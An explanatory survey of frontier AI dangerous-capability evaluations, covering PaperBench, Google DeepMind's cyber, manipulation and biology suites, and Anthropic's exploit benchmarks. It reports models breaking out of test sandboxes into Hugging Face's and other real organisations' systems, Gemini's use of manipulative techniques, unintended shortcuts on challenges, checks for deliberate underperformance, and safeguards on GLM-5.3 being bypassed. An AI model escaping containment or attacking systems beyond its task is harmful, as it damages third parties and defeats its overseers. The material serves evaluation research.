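For comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They made three separate attempts to reproduce each of four papers, working part-time under conditions close to the agents'. After a week, OpenAI graded the attempts and extended only the best one for each paper by up to three weeks. One of the four extended attempts ended after 24 hours of work, which left three papers for the main comparison.

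On those three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score hardly moved after that. The people started slowly, probably because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about a day. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 on the full set of papers raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

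The comparison favours the people in one respect, since it sets the best of three human attempts against an average for o1. The participants could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the comparison doesn't show how people perform without AI. Three papers are too few to measure the gap precisely, but these limitations don't easily explain o1's early plateau.

The human level on PaperBench is well below 100%. The best human attempts earned 72.4% for code, 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for matching results. Starace and colleagues did not expect even the original authors' code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or has bugs.

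### The cheap version

A 12-hour attempt by o1 at one paper cost about $400, or $8,000 for all 20, and grading all 20 added $1,320. Running and grading the full set three times would cost about $28,000. Grading has become somewhat cheaper, but *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), which used the full test, reported that grading cost $832 for one pass through the papers and described this as a real limit on repeated runs.

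OpenAI anticipated the problem and released a reduced version, PaperBench Code-Dev. The agent writes code that nobody runs, and the judge checks only the code-development criteria. This removes the need for a GPU and cuts the cost of grading by about 85%.

Unfortunately, Code-Dev is a poor guide to the full benchmark. In o1's runs, the two scores had a correlation of 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives 0.23, so differences in Code-Dev scores accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in full scores. OpenAI's best-fitting line was

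full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points

Code can read well and still crash, run out of memory or give the wrong answer. The opposite failure is also common. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes "runnable but unfaithful code", which gives plausible results but replaces the paper's method with a generic one. Code-Dev can catch unfaithful code if the judge reads carefully, but it can't catch code that breaks only when run, while the full benchmark checks for both.

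### Scores since 2025

Most of the later scores are for Code-Dev. The table gives OpenAI's original result and a selection of later ones. These come from Hu and colleagues, the *Kimi K2.5* report (2026) on a Chinese open-weight model, and Alibaba's Qwen team, which tested several companies' models alongside its own.

| Published | Model | Code-Dev score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o1 | 43.4% | Starace and colleagues |
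| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 63.7% | *Kimi K2.5* |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | *Kimi K2.5* |
| August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ReproAgent | 73.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | Qwen |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | Qwen |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | Qwen |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | Qwen |

Models have become far better at writing research code, and Code-Dev is close to saturation. An older model scored 73.7% with the ReproAgent scaffold, which turns each paper into a detailed list of coding requirements, but newer models score higher with OpenAI's plain BasicAgent.

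Qwen lists the test as "PaperBench" in its results table, and only a note explains that the scores are for Code-Dev. The 93.0% and the well-known 21.0% from 2025 therefore come from different tests. The line OpenAI fitted to o1's results would convert 93% on Code-Dev to about 47% on the full benchmark, but o1 was bad at running experiments, so newer agents may score much higher.

Qwen also changed the judge, using Claude Opus 4.6 instead of o3-mini. A judge that wrongly failed 17% of good code could hardly give any model a score of 93%, so the new judge must be either more accurate or more lenient. JudgeEval is designed to determine which, but Qwen's model card reports no JudgeEval results for the new judge.

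Mixing up the two versions has also affected comparisons with human experts. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCode*, report that their agent surpassed human experts on three papers, scoring 75.9% to the experts' 72.4%. They describe 72.4% as the experts' replication score, but it covers only the code portion, and the experts' overall score was 41.4%. The result is impressive as a comparison of code, but it does not show that the agent was better at reproducing research.

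Hu and colleagues make a similar mistake in their paper-by-paper comparison. For the first two papers, they report scores of 16.6 and 24.8 for BasicAgent and 67.8 and 76.9 for their own system. BasicAgent's scores match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the *full* benchmark in 2025, so much of the apparent gain of more than 50 points could come from an easier test and a newer model.

Contamination is also a growing concern. Almost all the papers' authors have put their code online. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for most models to have memorized the code, but warned that this could change. The code had been online much longer by the time 2026 models were trained, and a blacklist cannot stop a model from reproducing memorized code. Code-Dev seems particularly exposed because such code can earn full marks without being run. OpenAI keeps a separate set of papers for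 internal use, which could help show how much memorization contributes to scores.

Developers can also train models on this kind of task. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes a large collection of replication tasks with automatically generated rubrics, with the grades used as a training reward. The resulting agent, Faraday, uses a fairly small model but outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks held back from training. In 2025, OpenAI found that models could not write reliable rubrics on their own, which was one reason PaperBench stopped at 20 papers. If the newer rubrics are good enough, researchers could build much larger tests.

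### Stricter tests and other sciences

Replication is much easier when the agent has the original code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code received the authors' materials for 54 papers and fully reproduced 78.0% of them. OpenAI's Codex fully reproduced 35.8%, partly because it struggled with code that would not run on a new machine. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) sets a harder task in the same field because it does not give agents the new data they need to test a published claim. It also gives partial credit, using 3,128 checkpoints across 39 cases.

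Agents have done worse when they had to rebuild scientific work from a paper alone. In March 2026, the best agent scored 34% overall on a physics benchmark that is also called *PRBench*. That agent was good at understanding methods and following instructions, but no agent got from the paper to the correct numbers on any task.

PaperBenchX, which the company UniPat AI released in October 2026, extends the approach to 93 papers in 12 fields, including chemistry, materials and biology. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes how it works in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). Agents use each field's specialist simulation software and submit a workflow. The graders delete every output, disconnect the network and run the workflow again. They accept a result only if they can trace it to the calculation that produced it, which partly closes the loophole in PaperBench's result criteria.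 The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers (13.98%).

That figure and Qwen's 93% can both be right. PaperBenchX covers unfamiliar software and requires working results, and its headline figure gives no partial credit. Each paper has about 34 criteria, so an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about 17% of the time. Partial credit is better for tracking progress, but someone who wants to rely on a replication needs every step to be right. In practice, the agents made far more than occasional mistakes. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and scaffold that UniPat AI tested, they scored about 62% for both modelling and running the simulations, and 43% for validating the results.

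None of these tests measures whether an agent can improve on the research it copies, which was the larger worry behind PaperBench. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, comes closer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the test's creators delete the code for a computer science paper's main contribution and ask an agent to write something better in five hours, without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the authors' version in 28 of 48 cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 22. The agents had a good deal of help, since the rest of the authors' code was still in place and somebody had already chosen a problem worth solving.

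## What have Google DeepMind's evaluation suites measured?

Google DeepMind keeps a suite of tests for each kind of danger, runs the suites on successive Gemini models, and replaces tests that have become too easy. OpenAI, by contrast, published MLE-bench and PaperBench as separate projects that anyone can download. Phuong and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's first suite in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Later Google DeepMind work cites that paper for its hacking challenges, simulated computer networks and forecasts.

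Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the suites work. The company runs all of them before the first public release of a new frontier model. It uses them on later versions only if routine benchmarks suggest that those versions are meaningfully more capable.

| Danger | Main tests | Result for Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
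| Cyberattacks | Hacking challenges | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 simulated full attacks | Reached |
| Automated AI research | Five research tasks | Better than Gemini 2.5 on two tasks | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | A study with 610 people | More persuasive than flashcards, but not measurably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Questions, expert red-teaming and an outside laboratory trial | Accurate answers without enough detail | Not reached |

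Google DeepMind also tests models for stealth and situational awareness, and it judged Gemini 3 Pro too weak at both to cause severe harm that way.

### Which parts of a cyberattack cost the most?

Most cybersecurity tests measure whether a model can break into something. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argued that such scores give defenders little idea of what to do. They proposed measuring how much money and effort a model would save an attacker across a fixed set of typical cyberattacks.

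To fill it, they used more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat-intelligence staff had catalogued, along with records of past breaches. The attempts include uses of Gemini by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The researchers chose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a target with traffic
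- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about

The catalogue shows what attackers tried to do with AI, which may not be what AI would help them with most. It omits attackers Google never noticed.

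Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated the cost of repeating 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated the days and direct expenses a Google security expert of median skill would need for each of seven stages without AI. The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

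| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malicious tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control (directing the tools remotely) | 3 | 6.4% |
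| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |

Google DeepMind also estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. A simple way to combine the two estimates is

saving = (share₁ × automated₁) + (share₂ × automated₂) + …

where each *share* is a stage's part of the total cost and each *automated* is the proportion of that stage a model could do. A model that automated half of weaponization and a quarter of reconnaissance would save an average of 0.5 × 35.9% + 0.25 × 19.2% ≈ 23%. One that automated the whole of installation would save only about 3%.

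These estimates are rough. All ten experts worked for the same company, and six of the attacks had only one initial estimate, which a second expert reviewed. A single attack can also distort an average. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

The choice of a median Google expert also matters. An amateur could not complete some of these stages however much they spent, so a model might add more risk by enabling new attackers than by making attacks cheaper. A 23% saving may hardly matter to an intelligence agency with a large budget.

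### Fifty hacking challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested a model on 50 challenges aimed at these bottlenecks. The challenges were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player must break into a system or get past its defences to find a hidden piece of text. They came from the private library of the company Pattern Labs. Using private challenges reduces the risk that the model saw them in training, but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

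An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed. The researchers concluded that it could not give attackers any breakthrough ability.

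They also reported success rates for four skills. The counts in this table are the ones that fit the published percentages and add up to 11 of 50.

| Skill | Success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.1% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

Rodriguez and colleagues argued from these results that other developers' tests focus too much on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect skills such as evasion, where AI shows more promise. They may be right, but the numbers are so small that one more success in reconnaissance would have doubled the success rate there. The researchers also suspected that the model did better at operational security because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, the gap partly reflects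 how the challenges were built.

The original aim was a "cost differential score", an overall measure of how much a model would lower the cost of attacks. The paper has success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings, but no such score. Experts still have to judge how much money attackers would save, based on the challenges a model solves.

### An early warning and what followed

Google DeepMind built its later testing on this work. Its "key skills" benchmark covers reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. The first version has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company had also tested an earlier Gemini model on three other sets of hacking challenges, at undergraduate, graduate and professional level. It retired those sets before testing Gemini 3 Pro because they added little information.

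Google DeepMind uses the benchmark in a two-step decision about whether a model has reached the company's critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". No test score can establish that directly, so the company first checks whether the model has reached a lower alert threshold.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to cross the alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them by finding an unintended shortcut. Specialists who read the transcripts counted those two as solved because they judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both without them.

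"Solved" has a generous meaning here, because a model needs to succeed only once in many attempts. If it has a probability *q* of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting credit after *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would get credit for a challenge about 78% of the time with 75 attempts, but only 18% of the time with 10. Allowing many attempts suits a test meant to detect danger, since an attacker can also try again, though in a real network each failure might alert the defenders.

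Gemini 2.5 Pro had more attempts per challenge (100), so the number of attempts does not explain the rise from 6 to 11. But Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps in each attempt and had extra tools, including web search. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the scores are not strictly comparable and said it cares more about measuring the newest model accurately. That is the right priority for a release decision, but it makes the suite less useful for tracking progress.

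Google DeepMind had expected the first version to become too easy, so it had developed 13 harder challenges with an outside company. Each simulates an entire attack. A model might have to study a network, exploit a flaw, map the machines behind it and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. After cybersecurity experts reviewed the evidence, Google DeepMind concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level. It kept safeguards against misuse in place as a precaution.

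The warning led to a harder test, as intended, but the second result is less conclusive than the first. Even if the 13 challenges are a fair sample of realistic attacks, a model that completed none of them could still be able to complete up to about a fifth of such attacks. Google DeepMind also defines the critical level by harm, so it's unclear how many of the 13 challenges a model would have to complete to reach it.

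Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms. Google has since moved to Gemini 4. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the second Gemini 4 model of October 2026, describing it as the company's strongest and promoting its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity".

### Credit for getting part of the way

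A score of 0 out of 13 doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. Suppose an attack has four stages, and one model always fails at the first while another always fails at the fourth. Both score zero. If each stage earned a quarter of a point, they would score 0 and 0.75, and the testers would know that the second model needs only one more skill. Scoring partial progress gives earlier warning, which matters most when an ability is improving quickly.

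Google DeepMind's tests of automated AI research use graded scores. The company took five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark by Wijk and colleagues (2024), leaving out two that require internet access. Each takes a human engineer several hours. In one, for example, the agent has to speed up a program that trains a language model. The benchmark measures an agent's result against a solution written by a person. In its simplest form, the calculation is

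progress = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (human result − starting result)

If a program starts at a speed of 100 units and the human solution raises it to 180, an agent that raises it to 140 scores 0.5, because it made 40 of the human's 80 units of progress. An agent that improves nothing scores 0, and one that beats the human solution scores more than 1.

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro two hours per attempt and ran 24 attempts per task. To estimate what the model could do in 32 hours, the company repeatedly drew random samples of 16 attempts and kept the best score from each. This is reasonable because the model can see its own score on most of these tasks and could pick its best attempt itself. On the one task where the score is hidden, Google DeepMind used the average instead, an adjustment that MLE-bench's pass@k does not make.

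Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others, but its overall score was still well below the alert threshold. The critical level for automation is much more demanding. To reach it, a model would have to be able to replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

Google DeepMind concludes only that a model is unlikely to be speeding up AI research as a whole if it does badly on this benchmark's few short research tasks. A model that does well might still be unable to choose a research problem or run a long project, so a high score doesn't show that it is speeding up research.

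For its next generation of models, the company also assessed AI research at Google as a whole. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that this research had not accelerated significantly from end to end, but that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

All these scores also depend on the tests running properly and the model performing as well as it can. Google DeepMind sampled transcripts from every area and checked them for 12 kinds of failure, such as broken tools and error messages from the test environment. It found no sign that Gemini 3 Pro was deliberately underperforming, although the model sometimes identified its surroundings as artificial.

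### Can Gemini manipulate people?

Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, the same year that OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A model would reach this level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm.

To test Gemini 3 Pro, the company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Of these, 421 discussed an assigned topic with a Gemini model. The company had told the model to persuade them of a particular position and had given it optional manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers also measured whether people were willing to sign a petition or donate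 to a related cause.

Google DeepMind compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't. If 30 of 100 people signed a petition after talking to a chatbot, the odds would be 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.43. If 20 of 100 signed after reading flashcards, the odds would be 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. The odds ratio would then be 0.43 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot made no difference compared with the flashcards.

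Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had a significantly larger effect than the flashcards on most measures. The study found no significant difference between the two models, and neither came near the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro could still be modestly more manipulative, because a study can easily miss a difference of that size between two chatbots.

A second test measured how often the models use manipulative techniques, whether or not the techniques work. Another chatbot played a user with a decision to make, and the researchers counted the techniques in Gemini's replies. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google DeepMind found no evidence that using them more often had more effect. It based its judgement mainly on the human study, because the critical level concerns people who misuse a model on purpose.

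The human study cannot distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Unlike flashcards, a chatbot can answer objections, so Gemini might have changed minds with relevant, accurate arguments. A third group, talking to a model instructed to persuade honestly, would have helped to distinguish the two. The trial was also too small to reliably detect rare effects that could matter across a large population. A model that changed the behaviour of one person in 200 would look harmless in a trial of this size, but it would affect 5,000 people in a million.

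*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends this work to public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants make decisions with real stakes, so the study can measure more than their stated willingness to act. It also examines whether particular manipulative techniques correlate with changes in belief or behaviour. A model may use more of these techniques on people who resist, which could make an effective technique look useless in this analysis.

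### A biology threshold that moved

In biology and related weapons areas, Google DeepMind tests whether a model would give people with low or moderate resources enough help to cause additional severe harm. It starts with multiple-choice questions. As with RE-Bench, a low score on these is more informative than a high one.

Experts then ask the model open-ended questions and work through detailed attack scenarios, comparing its help with what they can find online. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were usually accurate, but they offered little new information and too little detail to act on. The main benefit was saving time. Outside testers of the chemical and biological risks similarly thought the model might save time for people with technical training, but that it gave less-trained people minimal help and sometimes made things worse for them.

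Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This appears to be the trial that Hong and colleagues published three months later, which found that AI gave little benefit in completing the core tasks. The assessment team therefore used outside research in a release decision before it was public, though the evidence came from an older model.

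Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Further analysis convinced the company that the model had not. Google DeepMind placed the later Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold, even though it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting.

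The September 2025 version of the framework, which came in between, puts more weight on the additional harm a model would probably cause in the real world, and less on its abilities in isolation. The laboratory evidence gives some support for this change, since high scores on written tests have not translated into much practical help for novices. But the change also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check, because estimates of expected harm, unlike test scores, depend on the company's attack scenarios. Google DeepMind itself calls those estimates "highly uncertain". It kept its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro, so the new threshold did not make that release less cautious.

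In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another step below the critical level, called "tracked capability levels". Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels require assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant. An alert threshold prompts closer scrutiny, while a tracked level also commits the company to act on what it finds. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 4 Argon separately against the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for the risk of losing control of a model.

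## What have Anthropic and other developers published?

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team publishes mainly through technical posts on the company's website. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, there are 38 posts, and the team aims to produce evidence of emerging risks and build early versions of defences. Its recent work is mostly about computer security.

In 2025 much of this work involved outside partners. Anthropic's *LLMs with cyber toolkits can conduct multistage cyber operations* (2025) describes Incalmo, a toolkit developed with Carnegie Mellon University that turns a model's ideas about an attack into technical commands. With Incalmo, models without special training in hacking completed multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines. Anthropic worked on *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which also supplied Google DeepMind's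 50 hacking challenges. Anthropic also entered Claude in hacking competitions designed mainly for people. Claude often finished in the top quarter but did worse than the best human teams on the hardest problems.

### Looking for flaws nobody knew about

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that by April 2026 the team's newest model had mostly saturated their benchmarks, so they had it look for unknown flaws in real software instead. This also avoids contamination, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found.

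The researchers put each copy of the model on a machine with no internet access, gave it the program and its source code, and essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and separate copies started on the most promising ones. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions and wrote a report. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important. The researchers concentrated on memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, partly because a standard tool can confirm them without relying on a model's opinion.

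One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but the total is the fairer price because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. That total also covers several dozen other findings.

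After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to do something such as run the attacker's code on the victim's machine. The team gave Mythos Preview a set of Firefox flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

Over 99% of the flaws the team had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes of some of the reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Changing one character of the document changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text. The team promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that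 the team had that document in April. A hash can't show how many searches failed, though, or whether a flaw is as serious as the team believes.

To check Claude's severity ratings, the team had outside contractors review 198 reports, and they gave 89% of them the same rating as Claude had. Carlini and colleagues say that if this rate held for the rest, they would have more than a thousand critical flaws. But the team sends its most severe findings to the contractors first, so the 198 may not resemble the others.

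*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026), by the security company Vidoc Security, reports testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws found by Mythos that were already public and patched. It concluded that the main building blocks were available outside Anthropic's restricted programme but were still hard to use reliably. This is a useful check, but the task was easier than the original search because the programs containing serious flaws had already been identified.

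### How quickly does a patch become an attack?

When a company fixes a flaw, the fix itself shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what changed, and attack everyone who has not yet updated. This used to be slow, specialised work. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, measured how much of it models could do by themselves. (An N-day is a flaw that has been public for some number of days.)

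The researchers used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites, and 21 for the kernel, or core, of Windows. For Firefox, the model received the source code changes and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. Windows was harder because its source code is secret, so the model worked from the compiled program and an approximate reconstruction of its code. All the Windows flaws dated from after the models' training data ended.

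The researchers graded two stages. A model passed the easier stage if it crashed the unpatched program by triggering the right flaw. To pass the harder stage in Firefox, its exploit had to read a random secret from a file that code in the engine should not be able to reach, and had to fail on the patched version. In Windows, the exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The researchers then reran the Windows exploits on a fresh machine, and a language model checked for cheating.

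| Stage | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's engine (18 patches) | 11 | 14 |
| Working exploit for Firefox's engine | 2 | 8 |
| Crash Windows (21 patches) | 15 | 18 |
| Full control of Windows | 0 | 8 |

The models performed similarly on the crash tests but very differently on the exploit tests, so a team that measured only crashes would have missed most of the change.

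These results allow three attempts per flaw, so Xiao and colleagues also tested reliability by having the better models try 50 times per patch to crash Firefox's engine. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 of the 18 patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one. If a model succeeds in all 50 independent tries, its true success rate is very likely above 94%.

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Firefox 148, which contained the fix, came out 18 days after the fix became public. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing charges, or about $2,000 each.

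A real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test also used the JavaScript engine by itself, without the full browser and its sandbox, which is meant to contain an attack that gets through the engine. Microsoft had judged exploitation unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, but this is weaker evidence against Microsoft's ratings than it first appears, because triggering a flaw is not the same as exploiting it.

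Xiao and colleagues describe the set-up in enough detail for other specialists to build something similar, but did not release the test software with the post.

### Benchmarks that other companies use

The team has also contributed to tests that anyone can run. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on three benchmarks from different sources.

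ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and splits the work of building an exploit into 16 abilities that a program checks. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of the flaws. No other model did this in the standard set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

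ExploitGym, led by the University of California, Berkeley, is much larger, with 898 patched flaws. Security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to it. Given two hours per task, and with some of the software's defences off, Mythos Preview broke in and captured the hidden flag 226 times, but it used the flaw that the task was about in only 157 of those. An attacker could use any way in, so 226 is the better measure of danger, while 157 better reflects the model's ability to exploit a particular flaw.

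Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench through a fellowship programme at Anthropic and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The benchmark tests whether AI models can attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. It contains 405 contracts that thieves attacked between 2020 and 2025, and it measures how much money a model can steal in a simulation.

The 2026 version used 12 newer attacks and allowed eight attempts at each. Mythos Preview's total was $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model's. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the total has been doubling every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. At that pace it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, but the benchmark can't measure such growth because Mythos Preview already exploited all 12 contracts. Money is also an uneven measure of skill, because the amount a contract holds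 may not reflect how hard its flaw is to exploit. Much of the gap between the models came from two contracts.

An experiment on contracts with no known flaws produced a far smaller figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5's simulated takings were $3,694, and running it cost about $3,476, so in late 2025 the search roughly broke even. This result is more informative about an attacker's incentives than the simulated millions from contracts that real attackers had already exploited.

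Cheng and colleagues released SCONE-bench's data and testing software. Other developers have since adopted the university benchmarks. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported scores on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyberGym, an older Berkeley test of finding and reproducing flaws. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Here too, the leading models differed much more when the test required a working exploit. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

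Anthropic then tested the rival model itself. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can check the result. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also published its own assessment of the model's hacking ability 12 days earlier.

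### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Of these four, Meta has the clearest record of publishing reusable tests of dangerous capabilities. It released CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests with open code, in December 2023 and has extended it several times. The third version, from 2024, included a trial in which 62 Meta employees tried hacking exercises with and without Llama 3. Meta found no statistically significant uplift, but a trial of that size, like OpenAI's biology study, could easily miss a moderate effect.

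Microsoft's PyRIT, released in 2024, automates sending hostile prompts to a model and scoring the replies. It helps people run tests but doesn't define a dangerous capability or a level of concern. Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, from 2025, measures how well agents investigate an attack from security logs, which is a defender's skill.

Amazon's main contribution is a method that other developers could adopt for human trials, from the study led by its researchers that defined "material" uplift in advance. Amazon's 2025 report on Nova Premier applies the company's own safety framework to that one model. xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 mostly gives scores on tests that other organisations created, including Cybench for hacking and the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI uses. Reporting these scores helps readers compare models but doesn't add any new tests.

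### When the tests reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, had broken out of their isolated environment through an unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises an independent inquiry, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

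In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

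| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to give up, then broke into an outside organisation's machine | Used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, in four separate runs | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
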